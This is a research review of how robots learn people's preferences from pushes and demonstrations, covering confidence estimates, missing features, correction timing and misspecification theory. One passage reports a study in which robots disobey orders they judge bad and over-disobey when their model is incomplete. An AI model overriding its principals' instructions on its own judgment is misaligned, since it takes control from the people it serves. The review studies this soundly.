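|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0.00 |

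The plain rule is the first row. In the last row the robot keeps the weights it had before the push.

If nu is very small or very large, G0 goes to zero and the robot learns from every push again. Lambda is less of a problem, provided the designer uses the same value when fitting the curves and when running the robot. To fit the curves and choose a sensible nu, the designer needs a set of pushes where each person's intention is known. Bobu and colleagues could not automate this calibration, and they say that without it, nu and lambda can profoundly affect how well the method works.

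### Testing it with people

Twelve people who had never used the arm then corrected it while it learned. In two tasks it carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everyone used both the plain rule and the new one without knowing how either worked. When the robot lacked the feature, they also had to correct any other problems that resulted.

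The researchers measured regret as the difference in features between the path the robot took and the path it should have taken. When the robot lacked the feature, regret was significantly lower with the new rule (p = 0.001). The weights also changed less (p = 0.0025), whereas under the plain rule they tended to swing back and forth as people undid what the robot had wrongly learned. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the two rules. With only 12 people, the study can't rule out a small loss from the new rule, but regret showed no sign of one (p = 0.9991).

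People also noticed less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate it significantly better or worse at completing the task or at understanding how they wanted it done. The benefit is limited because ignoring pushes can't teach a robot to hold a cup upright if it has no feature for the cup's angle. It can only keep the robot from getting the height wrong while somebody tries to straighten the cup.

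### What should the robot do when confidence is low?

Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses for different settings. If the robot and the person are carrying something together, the robot could stop and ask what the person meant. If the robot is working by itself and the person steps in now and then, it could discard any correction it can't explain and carry on. It could also average over its hypotheses as usual. If all the probability is on a beta of 0, the input fits every theta equally well, so the input leaves the average unchanged and the robot in effect ignores it. The robot could also weight each hypothesis by its beta when planning, to give priority to the parts of the task it is most sure about.

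Discarding a correction is risky because the person may be right. In the example of keeping coffee away from someone's body, the unexplained pushes matter most. If the robot ignores them because its designer left out a feature, it returns to its path and carries hot coffee past the person again.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in a simple model in *Should Robots be Obedient?* A person orders the robot to take some action, and the robot either obeys or takes the action that is best under its estimate of the person's objective. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's hypotheses are right, the ideal robot does better than one that always obeys, because it sometimes disobeys. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.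 A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

They also proposed a test for missing features. Suppose a robot can choose between three actions with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the middle action is never the only best one, so the robot can't explain an order to take it. If such orders are rare under the right model, a robot that looks at just one order should nearly always be able to find weights that make the ordered action the best choice. Milli and colleagues therefore have the robot obey its first ten orders and count how many it can explain when it considers each one separately. If the count is too low, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

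A robot can give way to a push without learning from it, so giving way is compatible with discarding unexplained corrections. An arm under impedance control already yields for as long as the person keeps pushing. The more cautious approach is to yield to the push and leave the weights unchanged. This keeps the robot from learning something false, but the person will have to push again next time.

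In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), a person steers a robot arm by remote control, and the robot guesses the person's goal and helps them reach it. For each goal it knows, the robot estimates beta from how much worse the person's path has been than the best path to that goal, allowing for the time that has passed. The person's share of control is 1 / beta for the most likely goal, but if that beta is below 1, the person has full control.

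When the researchers steered towards a goal outside the robot's set, the probability of one goal in the set quickly rose to 100% because it was less unlikely than the others, but its beta stayed low. A robot that relied on the probability would have taken control away from the person completely, while one that relied on beta would have left the person in charge.

Eleven people then used the system with a simulated arm. On unfamiliar tasks, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with an older system that helps more as the arm gets closer to a known goal. They did about as well as with no help, which is the most one can expect from a robot that doesn't know the task. On a familiar task, the new system was no worse than the older one. The robot also asked for demonstrations of the new task when its confidence was low.

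The right response also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, make these costs explicit for spoken corrections that may be false. If the probability that a correction is right is p, then

expected loss from accepting = (1 − p) × cost of accepting a false correction

expected loss from rejecting = p × cost of rejecting a true one

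The robot can also ask the person or go and look, and each of these actions has its own loss. In one example, a simulated person says that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. Here p is 0.5 and either mistake has a loss of 1, so accepting and rejecting the claim both have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and looking has a loss of 0.10, so the robot opens the cabinet, finds no saltshaker and rejects the claim.

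The same arithmetic applies to a push. If wrongly ignoring a push is ten times as bad as wrongly learning from it, the robot should learn from it whenever the chance that it has understood the push is above 1 in 11. The update rule by Bobu and colleagues scales with that chance but does not depend on how bad each mistake would be, so it treats a push that protects somebody from hot coffee the same as one that protects the varnish on the table.

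Cheng and colleagues tested their method only in text-based household simulations, without people or a physical robot. The simulated robot needed fewer actions and questions when it used knowledge of where objects usually are, and its judgements were still right nearly 99% of the time. But the claims it judged were all about facts, which a robot can check by, for example, looking inside a cabinet. It mostly has to ask about preferences, such as whether someone minds coffee passing over their lap, because it can't find these out by looking.

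### Clumsy people and missing features

Situational confidence cannot distinguish a person who cares about something the robot hasn't modelled from a person whose movements are imprecise. The person who kept the cup out of direct sunlight used each of the three paths twice, and a robot with beta fixed at 5 favoured "laptop" by 104 to 1. If the robot also estimates beta, with the same eight combinations as before, the probability of "laptop" is only 57%, and 91% of the probability is on a beta of 0 or 1. This is a great improvement, but the robot would reach the same conclusion about a person who does care about the laptop and whose hands are so shaky that they also use each path twice.

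A person who wants something the robot has no feature for needs a robot with a new feature, while a person who demonstrates badly needs one that tolerates bad demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a gap in the hypothesis space from a mistake in the Boltzmann model of human behavior. Zurek and colleagues also note that a very clumsy operator who wants something familiar can look like someone who wants something new. Pushes can be ambiguous too, because a person who can only reach the arm from an awkward angle will waste effort even when correcting something the robot measures.

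Measuring each person's clumsiness beforehand might help. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does this by asking people to give input five times for each of four objectives that the researchers already know, then fitting beta to the results. This beta describes the person rather than the robot's understanding, and a robot could use it as a baseline. If someone's beta is usually around 5 and suddenly falls to 0.5, a missing feature is a more plausible explanation than clumsiness. The baseline would not account for a person being tired that day, or for a new task being harder than the ones used for calibration.

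The opposite problem arises when the robot has too many ways to explain what people do. The grid for demonstrations contained no negative weights. If the coffee robot allowed them, it could explain a demonstration of B in the new layout with weights of −0.5 for length and −0.87 for the laptop. These weights describe a person who likes long paths and likes the coffee near the laptop. With beta at 20, they give B a probability of 95%, so the robot would be highly confident and would not flag the demonstration, though it should.

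Demonstrations in the old layout would expose this hypothesis, because it makes B the worst of the three paths there. Bobu and colleagues recommend this kind of varied input, but a neural network with very many possible objectives could need a lot of it. Their experiments used only a few features and simple carrying tasks, so they don't show how quickly the test becomes less useful as the hypothesis space grows.

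### Naming what the robot is unsure about

If a robot learns less from a correction without telling the person, they may well conclude that they didn't push hard enough. More recent methods try to give the person more useful information than a low beta. Merker and colleagues replace the single beta with one for each feature. Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright might have a high beta for tilt and one near 0 for the laptop, and the robot can then tell them which of the two it is unsure about.

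To find these features, the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If a feature varies a lot, the person probably wasn't controlling it. The researchers first simulate people who do and don't care about each feature to establish how much variation is normal. The demonstrations alone still can't separate indifference from inattention, because a weight of 0 and a beta of 0 lead to the same predictions. So the robot reports that it is uncertain about distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that distance in mind.

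Twelve people tried this with a real arm, after the researchers told them about all four goals of the task. When the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved the behaviour it learned by only about 2% of the range between the worst and best available paths. When it just asked for more demonstrations, or first showed them what it had learned, the behaviour got slightly worse. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanation but not the detection.

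A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with questions. The robot discards what it had inferred about the features it is unsure of, shows the person two paths that differ in those features, and asks which is better. In simulation, this improved on the usual way of choosing such questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with people, discarding the unreliable estimates and telling people which features to look at each helped, and doing both worked better than either alone.

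Both methods assume that the important feature is already on the robot's list. They deal with underspecified features, such as the distance to a laptop, which the robot can measure but has poor evidence about. If the robot has no measure of the distance to someone's body, it can't notice that this distance varies and won't ask about it.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses what people say, rather than a low beta, to detect missing features. When somebody tells the robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, a language model decides whether the robot's existing features cover the complaint and, if not, proposes a new one. This partly avoids the problem of correlated features. For example, "keep that away from me" identifies the person as the concern, even if the corrected path avoids both the person and the laptop. However, the language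 model only answers yes or no, without measuring how well the features fit what the person did. The person also has to put the complaint into words. If someone silently shoves the arm away from their lap, the language model has no input, while the robot can still estimate beta from the force.

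## Do people correct robots in the way the algorithms assume?

When someone shoves a robot's arm away from their lap, the robot can learn from the direction and force of the shove. It could also learn from the timing, because the person let the arm get that far before acting. If the person leaves the arm alone on other days, the robot could take that as approval. Whether any of these inferences is right depends on how people supervise robots in practice.

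Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* that existing methods make three assumptions about people: they step in only when the robot is clearly going wrong, they judge correctly whether it needs a correction, and they trade precision against effort, since a more precise correction takes more work. Bajcsy and colleagues' update rule includes a term for effort, and the beta that Bobu and colleagues compute from a push depends on people not wasting effort.

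### A robot that sorts shapes

To test these assumptions, the researchers had 60 people supervise a seven-jointed arm whose task was to place coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 trials and could grab the arm at any time. For half of the people, the robot planned to succeed in 75% of trials, and for the other half in only 25%. When it planned to fail, it aimed either for a hole of the wrong colour or for a spot near the right hole.

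The researchers also varied legibility, which is how early an observer can tell from a motion where the robot is going. A legible motion exaggerates the robot's direction, so if there are two holes and the robot is heading for the left one, it swings out to the left straight away. A predictable motion takes the short, efficient path that someone who already knew the goal would expect. An illegible motion starts towards holes that aren't the robot's goal. The two levels of competence and three of legibility made six groups of ten people.

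Participants thought that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more for each success. In fact, the robot followed a fixed script, and everyone got the full bonus. People with the incompetent robot corrected it in 47 of the 64 trials on average and never saw it improve. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026), a review of 20 robot-teaching studies, found that scripted gaze and responsiveness can be enough to make people believe a robot is learning and adapt their teaching to it. So the corrections were probably sincere, at least early on. But by the fortieth trial, people might have treated a visibly improving robot quite differently.

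### When people step in

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot more and therefore to correct it later. They found the opposite.

| Motion | Seconds until the correction, incompetent robot | Seconds until the correction, competent robot | Path left, incompetent robot | Path left, competent robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | 14.8 | 13.6 | 4% | 16% |
| Predictable | 14.3 | 13.5 | 5% | 14% |

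They report no such difference for illegible motion. In the other two cases, the competent robot had also strayed less from the right goal when people stepped in. A method that assumes one fixed threshold for stepping in would therefore misinterpret people's interventions with at least one of the two robots.

The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. People who expect to place most of the shapes themselves may also find it convenient to let the robot carry them nearly all the way first. The statistical tests treat 1,950 corrections by 60 people as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Still, a threefold difference in the remaining path is large.

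Other laboratories have also studied timing, but not competence. In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons asked eight people to correct an arm that put a peg in a hole, poured foam balls from a cup, and drew and erased a square. People typically pushed two to four seconds after an error began, and sooner if the error was dangerous. At 20 centimetres a second, an arm carrying coffee moves 40 to 80 centimetres in that time, so it may have passed the laptop before the push comes. If it has, the robot bends part of its path far from the laptop, the laptop feature hardly changes, and the update rule attributes the push to something else.

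People may not be reacting to a single bad movement at all. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising simulated robots in three tasks and taking over by remote control. They compared the robot's actions with the best available ones. The robot's actions were about equally good at the moments when people took over and at the moments when they didn't. The difference lay in the stretch before, because people tended to take over after progress had stalled or gone backwards. The researchers turned this into a simple rule:

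probability of stepping in = high if progress over the last k steps is below a threshold, low otherwise

They then used the rule to simulate people and ranked six learning algorithms by performance. The ranking matched the one from tests with four real people. Simulated people who reacted to single bad actions gave a ranking that matched less well. But progress here means getting closer to finishing the task. An arm that carries coffee over a laptop is making good progress towards the table, so the rule wouldn't predict a push from someone worried about the laptop.

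In *MILE* (2025), Korkmaz and Bıyık instead model a person who steps in when they predict that the robot is about to fail, without having seen what it does next. This would allow for early pushes, including some that turn out to be unnecessary.

When people step in also depends on their experience. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each recording, participants could help the robot once by giving it a point to drive to. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced people, who gave the robot time to recover on its own. Since everyone saw the same robot behaviour, the difference must have come from the people. However, only five participants counted as experienced, and nobody touched a robot.

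### Missed and needless corrections

The second assumption is that people know when a correction is needed. Wang and colleagues report that people missed more necessary corrections with the incompetent robot, failing to correct 11.3% of its planned failures, against 2.8% for the competent robot. People made more needless corrections with the competent robot, correcting 9.8% of its planned successes, against 2.0% for the incompetent robot. The researchers had expected the opposite in both cases. Legibility made no significant difference.

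These rates don't match the number of corrections reported in the same paper. The incompetent robot was set to fail 1,440 times and succeed 480 times. If people had missed 11.3% of the failures and corrected 2.0% of the successes, they would have made about 1,287 corrections, but the paper reports 1,411. For the competent robot, the rates imply 608 corrections, but the paper reports 539.

The paper also gives a "false omission rate", the share of uncorrected trials in which the robot had planned to fail, of 4.1% for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one. The numbers fit if the labels of this rate and the missed-correction rate were swapped. If people missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's 1,440 failures, that would be 59 failures, or 11.6% of its 509 uncorrected trials. This is close to the 11.3% published as its missed-correction rate. For the competent robot, the same calculation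 gives 2.5%, against a published 2.8%.

So the labels are very probably swapped and the published conclusion about missed corrections reversed. People missed more of the competent robot's failures (7.1% against 4.1%, p = 0.022), as Wang and colleagues had predicted, but the difference is no longer significant if the first eight trials are left out (p = 0.51). The remaining corrections imply that people needlessly corrected about 6% of planned successes with either robot.

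The results on timing don't depend on these rates, but the counts may also partly explain those results. About 17% of the corrections to the competent robot interrupted a move that would have succeeded, compared with 2% for the incompetent robot. A robot on its way to the right hole has hardly strayed from its goal, so these corrections would lower the competent robot's average.

Pang and colleagues found many more needless corrections. People spent about as long correcting motions without errors as correcting faulty ones. The researchers had told participants what kinds of errors to expect, and at least three quarters of the trials contained one, so people may have started pushing in anticipation. These conditions are unusual, but someone whose robot recently made a mistake may also expect errors.

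### What silence tells the robot

Suppose a share p of the robot's moves would fail, people miss a share m of those failures, and they needlessly correct a share u of the good moves. By Bayes' rule,

P(failure given no correction) = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − u))

With the rates that fit the counts, about 12% of the trials that people left uncorrected would be failures for the incompetent robot, compared with 2.5% for the competent one. If the incompetent robot treated the lack of a correction as approval, it would count those failures as successes.

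The same calculation for corrections gives

P(failure given a correction) = p × (1 − m) / (p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × u)

This is about 98% for the incompetent robot and 83% for the competent one. The same push is therefore stronger evidence of a mistake when the robot is incompetent. People's error rates were similar for both robots, so nearly all of this difference comes from p. To interpret a push or its absence, a robot needs a reasonable estimate of how often it makes mistakes.

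These percentages come from a task in which each shape had one right hole and everybody could see it. Preferences are less clear-cut. If the robot carries a cup five centimetres higher than somebody likes, they may well decide that it isn't worth getting up to correct. The robot would then get no information about a preference that the person has.

### Does more effort buy more precision?

Wang and colleagues measured effort as the total torque people applied during a correction, and precision as how close the shape's final position and rotation were to the correct ones. They report that effort and precision rose together, and take this as support for the third assumption.

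The relationship is very weak. The correlations in the six groups range from 0.01 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Even the strongest accounts for about 3% of the variation in the rankings. In four of the six groups, including all three with the competent robot, the correlation is too small to distinguish from zero. The other two groups are those in which the incompetent robot had predictable motion and those in which it had illegible motion.

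A correlation is also an indirect test of whether people trade effort against precision. Someone who balanced the two perfectly might push hard when the robot was far off and lightly when it was nearly right, and end up equally precise both times. To test the trade-off directly, researchers would have to make the robot harder to move and see whether people settled for less precise results. The study gives little reason to believe that people are more careful when they push harder, or that a person who pushed inefficiently must have wanted something the robot hasn't modelled.

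### The timing of a push as evidence

If the timing of a correction depends on what the person wants, the robot can learn from that timing. Suppose the arm has carried the cup high from the start, and the person pushes the arm down and sideways just as it reaches the laptop. The direction of the push fits a dislike of the height and a concern for the laptop equally well, but someone who disliked the height could have pushed at any time. If the probability of a push at that moment is 5% for someone who dislikes the height and 30% for someone concerned about the laptop, the timing alone favours concern for the laptop by six to one.

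Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this idea on 3,585 corrections by 120 people, with the same arm and shape-sorting task. They trained a neural network to predict when a correction would come, using seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal. The network did better than one that used only the efficiency of the path, which a Boltzmann model would normally use. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions. People seem to have paid more attention to how the robot was moving than to how far it still had to go.

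To infer which spot on the board the person had in mind, the researchers combined two likelihoods:

P(goal) ∝ P(timing given goal)^0.8 × P(start of the push given goal)^0.2

For corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path, combining timing with the start of the push located the goal better than either alone. With later corrections included, the combination did worse than the start of the push alone. Timing also didn't help when the robot could use the point where the person let go, because that point was nearly always very close to the right hole.

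About three quarters of all corrections came in the last tenth of the path, which limited how useful timing was in the experiment. This also supports the first assumption, since most people waited until the robot was about to put the shape in the wrong place. In a task where the damage happens on the way, such as carrying coffee over a laptop, people would likely have to correct the robot sooner.

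### Learning from the moments before a push

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used the 876 corrections that came before that last tenth. They turned each one into many small comparisons in which one moment counts as better than another. Some compare the corrected path with the rest of the robot's plan, either as a whole or at 30 matching points. Others compare moments before the push, and for these the researchers had to guess how the person's opinion of the robot changed over time.

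One hypothesis is that the robot's behavior gets steadily worse from the start until the person pushes it. The other is that its behavior improves up to some moment, then gets worse until the push. Nobody observes when that peak occurs, so the program alternates between estimating it and using the estimate to learn a value for each moment.

The researchers tested how well the learned values identified the right hole, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, and how well they predicted the time left until the push. Lower scores are better on both measures.

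| Comparisons used | Divergence from the right goal | Error in predicting the push |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path against the plan, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path against the plan, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before the push, steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before the push, peak and drop | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The corrected path was best for inferring what the person wanted, and the moments before the push were best for predicting when they would act. A model that learned from both did well at both tasks, and about as well on people it hadn't seen in training. Shuffling the order of the values made it significantly worse at predicting the push, so the way the values changed over time was useful for prediction. All these figures are for small neural networks. With a weighted sum of features, which most of the methods for learning from pushes use, the best divergence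 was 1.57.

Steady decline beat peak and drop on both measures, but this is weak evidence about what people are thinking when they correct a robot. The researchers trained the networks to find the right hole using the true answers, so the learned values reflect more than people's behaviour. The push predictions also covered only trials with a push. Steady decline is also an odd description of many corrections. If the arm carefully goes around the laptop and then drifts towards somebody's lap, the robot would learn that each step of the detour was worse than the last. Peak and drop avoids this, but the program has to find the peak first, which may be hard with only a few hundred examples.

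All three Yale studies use the same robot arm and task, and the two from 2026 share a dataset. Both attribute that dataset to the 2025 study, which reports only 60 people, so the dataset probably includes the 2025 study's corrections. The evidence on how competence affects timing, and on how the two hypotheses compare, therefore comes from a single laboratory. The finding that the robot's behaviour over a stretch of time matters more than any single moment has better support, because Teegavarapu and colleagues found the same with different people and tasks.

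Pang and colleagues used the moments before a push more directly, as an example of what not to do. Their robot represents a task by how much time it should spend in each position, averaged over demonstrations. It gives the corrected path a positive weight in this average and the behaviour just before the push a negative one. In one version, the robot also gives a negative weight to what it had planned to do in the next 1.5 seconds, in case the person was reacting to what they expected to happen.

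They tested this on a robot that had to keep a cup upright. After five ordinary demonstrations, it still tilted the cup by more than 20 degrees. Replacing four of the demonstrations with corrections reduced the tilt by over 30%, and by nearly 50% when the robot also used the negative examples. Negative examples helped less when the task was wiping a whiteboard. The method assumes that the robot did something wrong just before each push. But in the researchers' first experiment, people also pushed the robot when it was making no mistake, and each of those pushes would have taught it to avoid doing the task correctly.

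## How much damage does a wrong model of the person do?

A robot that measures everything people care about can still misread them if they push it when it is doing nothing wrong. We now assume that the person's true weights are among the robot's hypotheses and that only the assumed link from weights to behaviour may be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this behavioural misspecification. The robot will still find a best-fitting objective, but that objective may not be the person's.

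### The same behaviour from opposite objectives

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a robot can't use behaviour alone to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. The paper describes a person as an objective plus a planner. The planner, which includes the person's biases, turns the objective into actions, and the robot sees only those actions.

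Suppose the robot has watched the person for so long that it can predict their every move. In the coffee scene they always take path B, around the laptop. All of these explanations fit:

| The person's objective | The person's planner | A robot with this objective |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the laptop, keep the path short | Picks the best path | Takes B |
| Nothing matters | Produces the usual movements regardless | Does anything |
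| Make exactly these movements | Picks the best movement at each moment | Copies the person |
| Avoid exactly these movements | Picks the worst movement at each moment | Does anything else |
| Endanger the laptop, keep the path long | Picks the worst path | Carries the coffee over the laptop |

Rearranging the table between demonstrations doesn't help distinguish the explanations, because they predict the same behavior in every scene. In the Boltzmann version of the last row, a beta of −5 with weights (−0.6, −0.8) gives every path the same probability as a beta of 5 with weights (0.6, 0.8), because the minus signs cancel. Roboticists rule this out by requiring beta to be at least zero, a sensible assumption about people that no demonstration could confirm.

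The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest, but this does little to separate the true objective from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the objective and the planner. Running the planner on the objective produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three middle rows add only a few lines of code to that description, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing both signs also takes very little code, so the true objective and its opposite are about equally simple.

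The true explanation is probably longer than the three middle ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. It has to specify each bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Program length also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true explanation could be one character long. Their result applies to languages that can express the simple operations above briefly, which seems a fair restriction.

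The possible loss is large. Whatever the robot does, observation can't rule out an objective under which it loses at least half as much as the worst behaviour could lose under any objective.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A few such assumptions might be enough for a robot to infer the rest from data. Researchers can also give people an objective and see how they behave, as the calibration study of beta did. This reveals the planner, provided people adopt the objective. So the result mainly rules out a robot that starts with no assumptions about people and learns them all by watching. Every method in use already assumes something, and the practical problem is how wrong those assumptions can be.

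### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a model of the person as a function that takes an objective and returns behaviour. The robot assumes the function f, while the person actually follows g. With unlimited data, the robot settles on an objective for which

f(robot's estimate) = g(person's objective)

The model f is robust to g if the two objectives then always agree by a chosen standard. Skalse and Abate use two standards. Under the weaker one, both objectives must have the same best behaviour. Under the stronger one, they must rank all possible behaviours in the same order, which matters if something blocks the best path and the robot has to choose among the others.

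Here the Boltzmann model describes single actions, each judged by the best total reward it can lead to. By the weaker standard, the model tolerates a good deal of error. The robot still learns the right best behaviour if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, even if the remaining probabilities are quite different from the Boltzmann formula. By the stronger standard, the model tolerates only a wrong beta. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error by either standard.

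A wrong beta is harmless if the robot can compensate by scaling its weights up or down. If a person has weights of (0.6, 0.8) and a beta of 5, as in the earlier example, a robot that assumes a beta of 1 infers weights of (3, 4), which have the right proportions. But if the designer has fixed the length of the weight vector at one, the robot's best fit is about (0.34, 0.94). Path C is best under those weights, so the robot takes a detour that the person wouldn't want.

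The convention that removed an ambiguity earlier therefore also removes this protection. Villin and colleagues' result also holds only if the robot allows weights long enough to absorb the error. They show that the resulting shortfall in the person's behaviour, measured by the robot's model, grows at most with the square of the relative error in beta.

### Small errors with large effects

People often care less about outcomes further in the future. A discount rate models this by multiplying the value of an outcome by a number such as 0.99 for each step before it occurs. Robots usually have to assume this number, and estimates of people's real rates vary widely. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models tolerates any error in the discount rate or in the dynamics (what each action leads to).

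That first paper counted two objectives as either equivalent or not, so even a trivial difference counted as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore uses a distance, which is 0 if two objectives rank all behaviours the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. The distance between the true and the inferred objective can reach 0.5, however small the error in the discount rate or the dynamics.

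The reason is potential shaping, the kind of change to an objective that doesn't affect behaviour. Suppose the robot assumes a discount rate of 0.99 and has learned an objective that includes this cost at every step, with heights in metres:

100 × (0.99 × next height − present height)

With a rate of 0.99, the "next height" of each step cancels the "present height" of the step after it, so nobody can tell from the demonstrations that the term is wrong. Suppose an engineer then finds that the person's rate is really 0.98 and corrects the planner. The terms no longer cancel completely, which leaves a penalty of 0.01 × 100, or 1, per metre of height at every step. The robot starts to keep the cup low, although the person never minded height. If the 100 were 1,000, the penalty would be ten times larger.

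Errors in the dynamics can do similar damage. Suppose the robot assumes that a cup tips over 10% of the time when placed on a certain mat. An objective with a cost of −99 for an upright cup and 901 for a tipped one then averages 1, the same as a flat cost of 1 for using the mat. If the true chance is 11%, the average is 11, while the flat cost is still 1. The person may be wrong about the dynamics instead. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to an agent's beliefs about the world, and examines what the agent might do elsewhere given all the beliefs that fit its behaviour.

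Skalse and Abate also show that nearly identical behaviour doesn't guarantee nearly identical objectives in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the objective. For example, two people with slight but opposite preferences will both choose almost at random.

These theorems are about the worst objective that fits, which a robot might never learn. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of objectives could remove the bad cases, as long as the set still includes the true one. A robot that can only weigh effort, height and closeness to the laptop can't represent the strange term above. So a small hypothesis space protects against errors in the discount rate, although it makes a missing feature more likely. A neural network that scores raw movements has much less of this protection.

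Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues that the objective is fully determined if we also know of some behaviour whose average cost is zero in every situation. If standing still has zero cost, for example, the strange term is impossible, because it would give an arm at rest one metre up a cost of −1 per step.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they also start with a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person who is arbitrarily close to the model in Kullback-Leibler divergence but whose weights the robot gets badly wrong.

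In their example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the robot has to infer one parameter. The person behaves exactly as the model predicts unless the parameter is near 0, when they hugely overvalue the numbers in an interval around 1. This interval is so narrow that the divergence stays tiny. If the robot happens to see a 1, it infers a parameter near 1 when the truth is near 0. But even this person would hardly ever pick a number in that interval, so the example needs both a very peculiar bias and a rare coincidence. Hong and colleagues also consider it unlikely in practice.

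Their positive result is a limit on the error:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

Here c measures how sharply the fit to the demonstrations worsens as the weights move away from the best-fitting ones. With unlimited data, the true weights' misfit is the divergence, and the best-fitting weights predict the person at least as well, so the two fits differ by at most the divergence. If the fit worsens by at least (c / 2) × distance², the true weights must be close to the best-fitting ones when the divergence is small relative to c.

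Hong and colleagues require this property, called strong log-concavity, of both the person and the model, but the short argument requires it only of the model, where the designer can check it. The Boltzmann model with a weighted sum of features has the property if the features vary independently enough among the paths people might take.

How much the limit guarantees depends on c. In the three-path example, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a beta of 5, c is at most about 0.26. A divergence of 0.05 would still allow an error of about 0.6 in a weight vector of length 1. If the laptop stands in a far corner, c is zero and there is no guarantee. c is also zero for the strange height term, because the demonstrations fit equally well with or without it. So the two groups' theorems are compatible, and the groups disagree about how often c is zero for real robots.

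Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting objective, which is rarely true, and don't show how common log-concavity is. Hong and colleagues give a small grid world where log-concavity fails, because going up is best if the goal is worth 0 to 4 or 6 to 10, but not if it is worth between 4 and 6.

They also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount rate. But for their grid worlds, with five actions and a goal worth 3, the formula limits the divergence only to 500 for discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97. A divergence that large would mean the model is useless, so the formula gives no useful guarantee here, and the case for optimism depends mostly on the experiments.

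In three grid worlds, the robot had to infer how much a goal was worth to a simulated person, who either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or was short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, the robot had to infer where a simulated pilot was trying to land. The pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In all these cases, the error in the robot's estimate rose gradually with the divergence between its model of the person and the person's actual behavior, and small divergences never led to large errors.

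Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten real people, who often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a policy to imitate them. They started with a model of a near-perfect pilot and mixed in more and more of the imitated behaviour. The estimate of the landing site improved steadily as they did so. This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number in each experiment, so it couldn't confuse one feature with another. Blending a model of people towards the right answer is also easier than improving it by guesswork.

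Robots often learn from people who are still learning themselves, as some of the pilots were, since people get better at guiding an arm with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring objectives from imperfect people assume those people's behaviour doesn't change over time, and it studies inference without that assumption.

### Options the person never had

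The Boltzmann formula compares what the person did with what else they could have done, and the robot may be wrong about those alternatives too. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper packet infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

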